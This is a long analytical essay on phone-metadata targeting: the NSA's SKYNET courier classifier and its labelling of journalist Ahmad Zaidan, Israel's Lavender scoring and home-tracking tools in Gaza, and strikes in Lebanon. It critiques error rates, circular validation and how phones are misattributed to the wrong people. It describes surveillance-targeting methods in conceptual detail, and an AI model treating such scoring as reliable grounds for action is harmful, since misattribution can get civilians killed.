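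An agency can't easily get more examples. about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* points out that many pictures are labelled as cats but few phone records are labelled as a terrorist courier's. To find more, the NSA searched Anchory, its database of intelligence reports, for reports from one office that contained the word "courier", and collected the selectors mentioned in them. The analysts removed numbers that weren't mobile phones and kept selectors with "interesting" travel patterns.

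A report about a courier can also mention his brother, his landlord or the man who sold him the phone. Filtering by travel may have removed some of these people, but it kept any whose journeys interested an analyst. The random forest was therefore partly learning what NSA analysts found interesting. According to a later slide, the classifier had discovered "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". This is weak evidence of success, since the analysts had chosen the training examples by the same criterion.

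The held-out test partly avoids this circularity because the model still had to find the original seven couriers. The fall in the false alarm rate from 0.18% to 0.008% therefore suggests that the added selectors did have something in common with the known couriers. But if the NSA had first noticed the seven because of the same kind of travel, the test would also favor that pattern.

### Tasked selectors as a measure of success

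For the full run on 55 million selectors, the analysts had no list of true couriers to check against, so they counted tasked selectors instead. They found 21 in the top 500, which led them to believe they were "on the right track", and they hoped this meant the detector was performing well "in the wild".

Chance can't explain the 21 tasked phones in the top 500, because 500 random phones would contain 0.64 on average. It could, however, explain the result from the earlier version of the forest. The slides report a sevenfold improvement over chance in that version's top 100, but this rests on a single tasked phone, and 100 random phones would contain at least one about 12% of the time.

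The baseline also shows that "tasked" was a broad category. If 0.64 in every 500 selectors were tasked, that is about 70,000 of the 55 million. The NSA had many reasons to watch a phone in Pakistan besides its use by an al-Qaeda courier. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list of top hits includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". These hits show that the classifier could pick out phones that interested the NSA, but not that it could recognise couriers.

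Some of the overlap may also be circular. Selectors that appear in intelligence reports about couriers are likely to be tasked already. If the analysts left the added training selectors in the population they scored, the forest would have ranked many of them highly because it had been trained on them as examples of couriers. The number of tasked selectors in the top 500 rose from five to 21 when the analysts added these selectors to the training data. The slides don't show whether the analysts removed them before counting.

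The other 479 phones in the top 500 are harder to interpret. Some may belong to unknown couriers, whom the search was meant to find, and others to bus drivers and traders. A high score alone can't distinguish between them, and the slides include no follow-up investigation of a sample, which would have been the most direct way to measure precision.

### Ahmad Zaidan

The slides name one result, the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. They identify it as "PROB" (probably) Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide shows his photograph and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. The selector did not necessarily score highest among all 55 million phones.

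Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once and received bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast. Peter Bergen, a CNN analyst who also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan a first-class journalist. Zaidan says in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015) that he published every interview he did and that American officials could have asked him about them at any time.

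The accusation did not originate with SKYNET. The government evidently had a file on him already, because the slide includes an identification number from the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), a US database of more than a million names. Nobody has published the evidence in that file, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it.

Zaidan and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) attributed the suspicion to a reporter's normal contacts with sources. That could explain the watch-list entry, but it doesn't fully explain the score, because the classifier did not trace calls from known suspects. Zaidan more likely scored highly because his travel and phone use resembled a courier's. The about:intel article argues that the result was not an algorithmic error, since couriers and investigative journalists both behave unusually.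 This is right about the classifier's narrow task of finding similar behaviour, but someone then made the error of treating the similarity as evidence about Zaidan's status.

Files from bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad support Zaidan's account of his work. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary and to suggest that he broadcast it on the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. He wanted any other influence on the programme to be indirect, which would have been an odd precaution if Zaidan had belonged to his organisation. In another letter he warned that journalists, "especially" Zaidan, might be under surveillance without knowing it. An intelligence agency could have good reason to watch the phone of someone who met bin Laden, even if it knew he was only a reporter.

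The analysts presented Zaidan's score as a finding, and The Intercept reads the slide as a demonstration of what SKYNET could do. If the watch list was wrong about him, the classifier and the list had made the same mistake, and their agreement looked like confirmation. Counting tasked selectors has the same flaw, because every innocent person already under surveillance who scores highly improves the result.

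Zaidan's later career doesn't settle what he was in 2012. He became media adviser to Syria's transitional president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in August 2025. He still held the post in August 2026, according to *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch* (Eyon, 2026). Jordan Daily reported that analysts saw the appointment as a possible opening to the Muslim Brotherhood, or at least to one of its former figures. Past membership would give some basis to one of the slide's two labels, but would not make him an al-Qaeda member or a courier.

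### Did SKYNET's errors kill people?

In February 2016 Ars Technica published "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people", by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup. According to Privacy International's summary, US drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, the government had classified most of them as extremists, and flaws in SKYNET meant they might have been innocent. Ball had called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic".

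The criticism of the statistics is mostly sound, but blaming SKYNET for the deaths requires evidence that it chose the people the drones killed. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that no such evidence existed. *Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz, 2016) summarises three of his points: the method was a normal way to find candidates in a large dataset, the candidates were leads for tracking al-Qaeda rather than likely targets, and the slides presented an experiment that was not yet in operation.

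The second point is persuasive because a living courier is valuable. The CIA found bin Laden by tracking one of his couriers, partly through calling patterns, and would have lost the trail if it had killed the man early. A courier detector is therefore an unlikely source for an automatic strike list, though an agency might still strike couriers, especially once it has learned what it can from them.

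The numbers don't fit an automatic list either. At the 0.18% false alarm rate, the classifier would have flagged about 99,000 innocent phones. Popular Science counts 3,994 people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 and infers that the government wasn't treating every match as a threat. At a rate of 0.008%, there would have been 4,400 false alarms. That is close to the death toll only by coincidence, since it is a projection from a 2012 test and the deaths occurred over more than a decade.

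The dates also make it harder to link the classifier to strikes. The CIA's campaign in Pakistan peaked in 2010, but the analysts still described their results as "preliminary" in June 2012. Anwar and Klonowska write that SKYNET is thought to have been in use since at least 2004, and they call its output a kill list. The name also covered other work, including the travel searches on phone records from 2011. But the courier slides don't connect the classifier to any strike, before or after 2012.

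Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeated a weaker form of the Ars Technica story, saying that the program may have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis. The NSA's own error rate supports this version if "mislabelled" means only that their phones scored above a threshold.

Robbins's argument has limits too, because the leaked slides are a small part of the record. They don't mention strikes, but that doesn't show that the output played no role in any. A high score could have led the NSA to put a phone under surveillance, and what it then learned could have contributed to a nomination. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* credits Robbins with asking whether and how the information was used, but argues that uncertainty still enters at several stages when a program like this is one source among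 many. Gerwitz makes a related complaint about the public reaction, arguing that if people blame a poor algorithm for the killings, the solution appears to be a better algorithm, and the officials who decide to kill escape attention.

A US court has considered once whether being listed by SKYNET meant being on the "Kill List", the informal name for the people the United States had approved for killing or capture. Zaidan sued the government, arguing that it did. In June 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim for lack of standing. The court assumed for the sake of argument that SKYNET had listed him, but called the inference that he was also on the Kill List "mere speculation", noting that he did not allege that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a US strike.

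The court ruled on what Zaidan had alleged and did not rule out that SKYNET had contributed to a strike. His fellow plaintiff Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, could continue his case because he described five near misses in Syria in 2016. Anwar and Klonowska attribute these near misses to Zaidan as well, but the court's opinion attributes them only to Kareem. According to the human rights group Reprieve, Kareem's case later failed because the government invoked state secrets. The case therefore produced no evidence about how the list worked.

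Little else is known about what happened to the classifier. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about it in 2015. One hint comes from a 2011 memo, quoted by about:intel, in which a researcher at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, admitted that highly accurate classifiers trained on labelled examples had "surprisingly little impact" there. Anwar and Klonowska found almost no credible information from after 2016 on whether the NSA had ended the program.

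## Lavender, home tracking and phone-based scoring in Gaza and Lebanon

Six Israeli intelligence officers say that Lavender's scores led directly to strikes, which nobody has shown of any SKYNET score. The officers, who all served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation that +972 Magazine published with Local Call, a Hebrew news site, in April 2024. The Israeli military rejects the central parts of their account.

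### From a few dozen targets to tens of thousands

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior. For each target, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the militant's rank, find his address and contact details, and learn when he was at home. With a few dozen names on the list, people could do this by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. A senior officer identified in the article as B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war and didn't know who they were.

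The army used Lavender to find them. According to the officers, the software learned the features of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and then searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target. B. said that on days when the officers ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept demanding more. He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

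A lecture by an Israeli officer supports part of this account. In February 2023, eight months before the war, the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, identified only as Colonel Yoav, described a system that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. He said it had found commanders of Hamas missile squads during the fighting of May 2021. He also said that his team ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Sariel's book is weaker evidence because it describes a machine he wanted and doesn't mention Lavender.

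| Reported fact | Who says so |
|---|---|
| Software rates people by their likeness to known militants | The officers and Colonel Yoav's lecture; Sariel's book recommends it |
| Scores run from 1 to 100 and cover almost everyone in Gaza | The officers |
| People set the threshold | The officers and the lecture |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the officers |
| A manual check found 90% of a sample correct | The officers |
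| The training data included civil defence workers | One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender |
| Software signalled when marked people came home | The officers |

### Learning from known militants and everybody else

Software usually learns to separate two groups from examples of both. An army has a list of people it believes are militants but no list of confirmed civilians, and the rest of the population includes both militants and civilians. Human Rights Watch infers from the lecture that the Israeli system used positive-unlabelled learning, a method designed for this situation. The people on the list are the positive examples, and everyone else is unlabelled.

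In a common version of the method, the software estimates how likely a person with a given pattern of behaviour is to be on the list already. If the list is a random sample of all militants and contains a share *c* of them, then

P(on the list | pattern) = *c* × P(militant | pattern)

and dividing by *c* gives the probability that the army wants. Suppose 1,000 people share a pattern and 100 of them are on the list. If the army knows a quarter of all militants, those 100 imply about 400 militants, so a person with this pattern has a 40% chance of being one. If the army knows half of all militants, the same 100 names imply only 200, and the chance is 20%.

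Nobody can calculate *c* from the list alone, so someone has to estimate how many militants the army doesn't know about. A wrong estimate changes what each score means but not how people are ranked. Nobody has published how Lavender's scores relate to probabilities, and a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that someone is a militant.

The method can work well if the known militants resemble the unknown ones, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh in saying that it relies largely on guesswork when an army applies it to a whole population. In Gaza, though, there is reason to doubt that they did. The army wanted Lavender to find junior members, but if Israel had not tracked them before the war, its list of known militants probably contained too many senior ones. A commander who talks to other commanders all day may use his phone quite differently from a man who guards a tunnel entrance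 twice a week.

The list may also have included people who weren't militants. The source who worked with the training team told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

In an invented example, Gaza has 30,000 fighters and 5,000 civil defence workers, and each group has its own pattern of phone use. The army's list has 1,000 names, of which 900 are fighters and 100 are civil defence workers. The list therefore includes 3% of the people with the fighters' pattern and 2% of those with the civil defence pattern. If the analysts set *c* at 3%, the software gives every civil defence worker a 2 ÷ 3 = 67% chance of being an operative. If they remove the 100 wrong names, that figure drops to zero. Real patterns overlap, so the effect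 would be less clear-cut, but errors in one-tenth of the list can put thousands of other people at risk.

More data wouldn't correct this, because the software would still reproduce the definition people gave it. B. described a similar effect after training, when the army at times used a broader definition of a Hamas operative. The machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", who in his view did not really endanger soldiers.

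### The 90% accuracy figure

For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. The officers say that intelligence staff then took a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, checked them manually and found that it was right about 90% of them. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons for each choice.

The figure is a precision, the share of marked people who really belonged on the list, and says nothing about how many militants Lavender missed. Its sampling error is modest. For an assumed sample of 300, the standard error is

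√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would be wrongly marked, or somewhere between 2,400 and 5,000 after allowing for sampling error.

But there is no good reason to apply it to all 37,000. The system marked that many people at its peak, when the threshold was low, and the officers don't say what threshold the staff tested. If, for example, the staff tested a stricter threshold that marked 15,000 people, and the army later lowered it and added 22,000 more, the precision of the full list would depend mostly on people nobody had sampled.

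| Share of the added 22,000 who are militants | People wrongly marked, out of 37,000 | Precision of the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,700 | 90% |
| 70% | 8,100 | 78% |
| 50% | 12,500 | 66% |
| 30% | 16,900 | 54% |

The top row is unlikely because every added person scored lower than everyone in the tested group, so mistakes should be more common among them if the scores carry any information. Mistakes were probably more common among lower scorers even within the tested group. For example, a precision of 99% in the upper half and 81% in the lower half would average 90%. If the staff tested the lowest threshold the army ever used, 90% would be a safe minimum for the stricter thresholds.

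The size of Hamas allows a rough check of the 90% precision figure. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recalls a source who used 40,000 as a round number for its militants. If 90% of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, the list would include 83% of the 40,000 (33,300 people) and wrongly mark only about 0.16% of everyone else in Gaza. SKYNET's first random forest had a similar false alarm rate but missed half the couriers. Lavender would have had to be much better than that to match these figures, and it may have been, because it had more kinds of data and many more examples to learn from.

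The 90% figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. The article first describes it as accuracy about a person's "affiliation with Hamas", then describes the other 10% as people outside its military wing. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll is affiliated with Hamas but isn't in the military wing. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training team, they would have counted a civil defence worker marked by Lavender as a correct identification.

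The officers don't say whether the 90% accuracy figure accounts for phones held by someone else. B. said that phones passed to relatives or other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes. If the 10% error rate covers only people Lavender misclassified, and phone errors were more common than that, the combined error rate was above roughly 20%. If it covers both kinds of error, Lavender misclassified fewer than 5% of the people it marked. The first reading seems more likely, because a manual check of a man's links to Hamas wouldn't normally show who was carrying his phone that week.

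### "Where's Daddy?" and strikes on homes without the target

To strike the people on its lists, the army also needed their locations. The officers said that its surveillance systems could automatically link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", then tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says that "Where's Daddy?" tracked people by the location of their phones. The group confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm the technical details.

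The officer who received the alert marked the house for bombing. One source said officers copied names from Lavender's lists into the tracking system and waited to see whom they could kill, which the source called "broad hunting." Another said he added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative on a day when strikes were slowing.

According to +972 Magazine, the army sometimes bombed a house when the target wasn't there, because officers had not verified his presence in real time. B. described the air force arriving at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses officers had marked. As a hypothetical example, if an alert comes at 10 p.m. and the target has a 3% chance of leaving in each hour, the probability that he is still there at 5 a.m. is 0.97⁷, or about 81%. Nearly one strike in five would then miss him even if every alert was correct, and a longer delay would increase that share.

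An alert can also be wrong from the start. A man may leave his phone at home to charge, or his wife may carry it home while he sleeps elsewhere, and cell-tower location may be too imprecise to tell his house from a neighbour's. The link between a man and a house can also go out of date. The officers acknowledged that the destruction of homes and the displacement of most of the population made the house-locating programs less reliable.

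A strike on the wrong house, or on the right house when the target is out, kills whoever is inside instead of the target. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The article also cites UN figures showing that 6,120 people, more than half of those killed in the first month, came from 1,340 families. The figures are consistent with a campaign against family homes, but don't show how the army chose the homes or how often the target was absent.

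The army also used phones to estimate how many civilians were nearby. Human Rights Watch describes an evacuation map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones, and officers told journalists that it influenced which weapons they used in each area. People whose phones have flat batteries can appear to have left. If 1,000 phone owners lived in a block, 400 stayed and 240 of those had no power, only 160 phones would still be visible, and the map would show 84% of the owners as gone when only 60% had left.

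It isn't clear how long the army used Lavender in this way. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, it ended at about the time the other sources say the army gave general approval to Lavender's lists. Another source said that everyone Lavender marked entered the tracking systems only after ground troops had moved into Gaza, a few weeks into the war. Abraham says in the podcast that for many months the only check on a marked person was whether he was male. Perhaps each officer saw only part of the operation. Nobody can responsibly estimate the number of deaths from Lavender's error rate until the dates are resolved.

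### The Israeli military's reply

The Guardian published the military's April 2024 reply in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it is lawful, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately. The military also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

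The Israel Defense Forces published a longer account that June and last updated it in October 2026. According to IDF (2024), a trained analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under these rules, a person's presence in Lavender can never be the sole basis for targeting him.

The military also argues that the tools prevent mistakes by showing analysts more relevant intelligence. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". This argument is reasonable, since an analyst may learn from a database that a phone number changed hands last year and avoid an error he would have made with only one report. In November 2023, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, the military also acknowledged using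 "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the two accounts can mostly be reconciled. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott 2024) suggests that the military describes what it designed the tools to do and its rules for using them, while the officers describe what people actually did in the first weeks. This is plausible, since much of the official reply concerns what directives require. Elliott also points out that the air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. That is evidence of haste, but those strikes came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists and must have included many buildings the army had chosen in other ways.

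Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in a comment under the article that Elliott had accepted the word of unnamed sources too readily. The warning is fair, particularly because all six officers reached the public through one reporter, Abraham. He says that when he has only testimony, he needs at least three people to confirm a claim and often finds four or five. Two of his sources also defended the reliance on Lavender, so they had less reason than an opponent of the system to exaggerate how little checking took place. One of them, B., agreed to be interviewed partly because he had come to see the policy of killing Palestinians in Gaza as "disproportionate", but he said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The other thought verifying junior targets was a waste of time.

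Elliott's explanation doesn't resolve the conflict between the military's statement that it doesn't use AI to predict who is a terrorist and Colonel Yoav's description of a system that rates people by their likeness to known militants. The denial is wrong unless the military doesn't count such a rating as a prediction or had stopped using the system before April 2024. In the version updated in 2026, the military concentrates on the narrower claim that the tools do not select targets autonomously, which is compatible with Yoav's lecture.

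*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Review records would be enough to test the most important dispute, which is whether analysts independently examined the people Lavender marked. If they did, and Lavender was right about 90% of those people, analysts should have rejected about 100 in every 1,000. A rejection rate close to zero would support the officers' account that they checked little beyond the target's sex. Elliott cites the Israeli academic Tal Mimran, who says lawyers and commanders do sometimes send back targets proposed by a machine, but the military has not said how often.

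### Phones and other data in Lebanon

Outsiders know less about how Israel chooses targets in Lebanon. Bulos's account relies mainly on an anonymous AI specialist who used to work with defence firms, and on Mounir Shehadeh, a retired Lebanese general. The specialist describes software that combines phone metadata, locations, SIM changes, app use and social media, sometimes with bank records or facial recognition, and links this data to one person across several devices. Shehadeh says Israel has had access to Lebanon's databases of phone subscribers and vehicle registrations for two decades.

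If they are right, Israel has more ways to catch a misattribution in Lebanon than it would with phone records alone, because drone footage can show that the person carrying a phone is not the person named in its records. But linking records can also spread an error, because once software attaches the wrong phone to a man's profile, the real user's calls and journeys are counted as evidence against that man. The specialist worried that flawed data would lead such systems to repeat mistakes "faster and with more confidence".

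Israeli officials have confirmed a more limited role for AI, separate from deciding who is a militant. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior military official describes software that helps the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon.

Some strikes offer indirect evidence about the use of phones in targeting. New Lines Magazine's *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* examines attacks from March and April 2026. On 23 March a missile killed Muhammad Ali Kourani, whom Israel called an operative of Iran's Quds Force, in one room of a flat east of Beirut. His wife and children survived in other rooms. Wes Bryant, a former US Air Force targeting expert, thinks Israel probably combined a phone's location with information from a human source. This inference from the result is sensible because a phone's location alone would be unlikely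 to identify the room.

On 5 April two bombs hit a block of flats in Ain Saadeh, also east of Beirut. They killed Pierre Moawad, a local official of a Christian political party, his wife Flavia and their neighbour Roula Mattar. Israel said that Moawad was "definitely not a target", and the intended target reportedly survived. The Lebanese army found no evidence that anyone had recently rented the flat above, despite rumours of a tenant linked to Hezbollah. Israel may have been wrong about who was in the building or when, or the bombs may have exploded one floor too low. There is no public evidence that Israel was following a phone.

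### The killing of Ahmad Turmus

Ahmad Turmus was clearly the man Israel meant to target. According to Bulos, Turmus switched off his smartphone on 15 February 2026 and left it at home the next day when he went to a meeting in a nearby village. Soon after he returned to Tallousa and switched it on, an Israeli officer called and asked, "Ahmad, you want to die with those around you or alone?" He answered that he would die alone, went out to his car and drove off. Two missiles hit the car less than 30 seconds later.

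The timing suggests that Israel was waiting for the phone to reappear, but doesn't prove it, because relatives said a drone had been circling over him all day. He had never changed phones because he assumed the Israelis already knew him.

Whatever its purpose, the call confirmed who had the phone and where he was, a check that the reported strikes on homes in Gaza lacked. Within minutes, the person holding the phone had answered to the target's name, and the drone could follow him to his car, away from his relatives. The call also warned him, so an attacker can use this method only when the target is already under observation and has little chance of escape. It would be hard to do for thousands of people at once.

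In L'Orient Today's *The Israeli army called a man in Tallousa on Monday*, relatives gave a similar account of the call. They said Turmus was at his uncle's house and told a 13-year-old boy to move away from the car. One of Turmus's sons denied reports that Turmus's wife and children had tried to stop him leaving, whereas family members told Bulos they had begged him to escape. Neither version gives reason to doubt his identity.

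The dispute is over his status. In a statement quoted in Long War Journal's *Israeli operations in Lebanon against Hezbollah* (2026), the Israeli military called him a liaison officer who handled "military and economic matters" between Hezbollah and the villagers, and said he had helped acquire private property for "terror purposes". The military released aerial images of the attack, but these could not show what his job was.

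Hezbollah announced his death under a nom de guerre, Abu Hussain, and gave him a military funeral. This is much better evidence of membership than any pattern of calls, but weaker evidence of what he was doing in 2026, because his family says he was a former fighter and Hezbollah might well give a former fighter such a funeral. A civilian job doesn't settle the question either. On the same day Israel killed Mohammad Qashaqesh, who drove children to school, according to Lebanon's state news agency. Hezbollah later named him as one of its operatives and gave him a military funeral too.

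Even by Israel's account, much of Turmus's work was dealing with the people of his village. The allegation about property comes closest to describing a military role, and Israel could support it with a deed, a payment or a witness, but not by proving that the phone was his.

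## How a phone is tied to the wrong person

The call to Ahmad Turmus confirmed that he had the phone, but most attributions depend on weaker and older evidence. An agency may have a customer record, an informant's word, a recognised voice, or a new phone that resembles one it already knew. Even if this evidence is correct when the agency gets it, it can be wrong a week later.

### How analysts attribute a phone

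A customer record shows the name the phone company wrote down when it sold the SIM. If the company took a thumbprint, the record also shows that this person was in the shop. But the record is weak evidence of who uses the SIM now, because the buyer may have given it away without the company finding out. Customer records are attractive because software can match millions of SIMs to names at once, as the system does in Airwars' fictional case. Israel could do the same in Lebanon if it has the access to subscriber databases that Bulos reports.

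An informant may know more, since he may have called the number and spoken to the man. At best, his word shows that he believed the number reached that person when he last used it. He may be confusing two men with the same nickname, repeating something he heard, or trying to get a rival killed. The former JSOC drone operator told The Intercept that mistakes were more likely in Yemen, Somalia and especially Pakistan than in Afghanistan, because the United States had fewer troops and informants in those countries. He gave no error rates, but his impression makes sense because an agency with fewer informants has fewer ways to discover that a phone has changed hands.

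A recognised voice is good evidence of who is using a phone, but only for that call. This method requires someone to listen to the call's content as well as use its metadata, and it can't attribute a text or an unanswered call. If a phone is shared, an analyst who hears the target on Monday can't assume that he also made Tuesday's calls. The check can also be much cruder. B., the senior Israeli officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that officers could quickly check a marked person's sex from a voice. This would reveal that a wife had her husband's phone, but not that a son or a brother had it.

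The last method is to match a new phone to a target's old one. Brandon Bryant, the former Air Force sensor operator, told The Intercept that targets learned to throw away a SIM and get a new phone, or to move the SIM to a new phone. Moving the SIM links the two phones. If both the SIM and the phone are new, analysts can look for a phone that appears around when the old one stops being used, calls many of the same people and is in the same place at night. The AI specialist who spoke to Bulos thought that Israel could still have tracked Turmus if he had switched SIMs.

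Matching rules out strangers' phones very reliably, but relatives' phones much less so. In an invented example, analysts accept a new phone as the target's if it spends its nights in the same cell as his old phone and calls at least ten of the old phone's 20 regular contacts. The target's own replacement phone passes this test 80% of the time, a stranger's new phone one time in a million, and the new phone of a brother who lives with him 20% of the time.

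likelihood ratio against a stranger = 0.8 ÷ 0.000001 = 800,000

likelihood ratio against a brother = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

If the target and two such brothers all start using new phones in the same week, a phone that passes has a 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 67%, chance of being the target's. Analysts who tested the method on random phones would think it was almost perfect, because a random sample would contain hardly any brothers. A match also covers only the weeks the analysts compared, so if the target later gives the new phone away, they have to start again.

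Two methods of identifying a phone's user are better than one if they fail for different reasons. A recognised voice is largely independent of the customer record, but the account of the shopkeeper who sold the SIM is not, because it comes from the same sale as the record.

### Inherited records and passed-on phones

Attributing a phone to the wrong person can get someone killed in two ways. Analysts may nominate a civilian as a target because a militant's records have been attributed to him, usually when he took over the militant's handset or number. Or they may nominate the right man, but someone else is carrying his phone when the strike comes. The timelines below are invented.

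| Date | Inherited records | Passed-on phone |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | Nabil, a fighter, calls two commanders every week | Nabil, a fighter, calls two commanders every week |
| 1 July | He sells his handset to Sami, a baker, who puts his own SIM in it | Analysts correctly attribute the phone to Nabil and nominate him |
| 8 July | Software adds the handset's old calls to Sami's record | The approver consents to a strike |
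| 31 July | Analysts nominate Sami | Nabil gives the phone to his brother Fadi |
| 1 August | A missile kills Sami, who is carrying his own phone | A missile kills Fadi, who is carrying Nabil's phone |

A call like the one to Turmus could have saved Fadi, who would not have answered to Nabil's name. The older records were correct in Fadi's case, so only a check that day would have helped. A call would not have helped Sami, because he would have given his own name and a drone could have confirmed that the man with the phone was the baker. The mistake in Sami's case was in the older records, and to find it an analyst would have had to notice that the handset changed hands on 1 July.

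Inherited records can also count against a phone's new user for months. If the software looks back 180 days, then on 31 July it covers 150 days of Nabil's calls and 30 of Sami's, so 83% of the period that makes Sami look like a fighter is Nabil's. Sami would have to keep the handset until late December before the last of Nabil's calls dropped out. Even then, they would remain in the agency's files if it never deletes records.

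Israeli intelligence officers described both kinds of error to +972 Magazine. They said Lavender sometimes marked Gazans who used a device that had once belonged to a Hamas operative, as happened to Sami. One of them, B., described cases like Fadi's, in which a target had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man" and the army bombed that person at home with his family. B. said this error was common but gave no count.

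Ordinary events cause both kinds of error. Most of them leave some trace in the records, but not always.

| Cause | Possible trace | When the trace is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Household sharing | Calls or journeys that don't fit one person's day | The users know the same people and stay near home |
| Lending | A sudden change in contacts or movement | The loan is short and the borrower calls nobody |
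| SIMs exchanged within a group | Several SIMs appear in one another's handsets on the same day | The handsets change hands too |
| Resale of a handset | A new SIM and new contacts in an old handset | The buyer is a relative with the same contacts |
| Reissued number | A silence, then a new SIM, handset and contacts | The agency has only the number, from an old list |
| SIM in another person's name | The registered owner is somewhere else while the SIM is in use | The owner and the user live together |
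| Cloned handset identity | One IMEI in two distant places at once | The copies are in the same area or on at different times |
| Loss and displacement | New contacts, places and devices | Everyone else's records change at the same time |

### Shared and borrowed phones

Some phones are shared. If a man takes the family phone to work in the morning and his wife and father use it in the evening, the records combine three people's contacts and habits. The combined pattern can look stranger than any one person's. For example, a night watchman and his school-age daughter could share a phone that crosses town twice a day and seems to be in use at all hours.

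The best figures on phone sharing are from Pakistan. They come from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, and are reported in Profit's *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (2026). In 2025, 68% of women and 93% of men owned a mobile phone. Among mobile internet users, 28% of women did not own an internet-enabled phone, compared with 4% of men. Many of these women must have been going online with someone else's phone, often presumably a husband's, father's or brother's.

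These figures show that sharing is common in Pakistan, but they don't give the proportion of men's phones that someone else also uses. They leave out women who own a basic phone and borrow another to make calls, and men who own a phone and sometimes use their brother's. They also go out of date quickly. Profit reports that the gap in smartphone ownership between men and women had narrowed by 18 percentage points, to 30%. Fewer people owned phones when the NSA ran its SKYNET searches in 2011 and 2012, so sharing was probably more common then. It may have been more common still in the areas where the United States carried out its strikes, since a national average includes large cities such as Karachi and Lahore.

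The available figures give only a rough indication of phone sharing in Gaza. Human Rights Watch cites the local telecommunications ministry's count of 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before October 2023, about one for every 2.2 people in a population of 2.3 million. This doesn't mean that every phone had two users, because many residents are small children and some adults have two SIMs. But Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza, and more than half of them can't have had a separate subscription. For those people, the system must have used other kinds of data or divided a family's phones among its members in some way that nobody has described.

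Sharing a phone mostly affects the records, while lending one matters more during a strike. The former JSOC operator said that targets who didn't know the United States was tracking their phones lent them, with the SIM inside, to friends, children, wives and other relatives.

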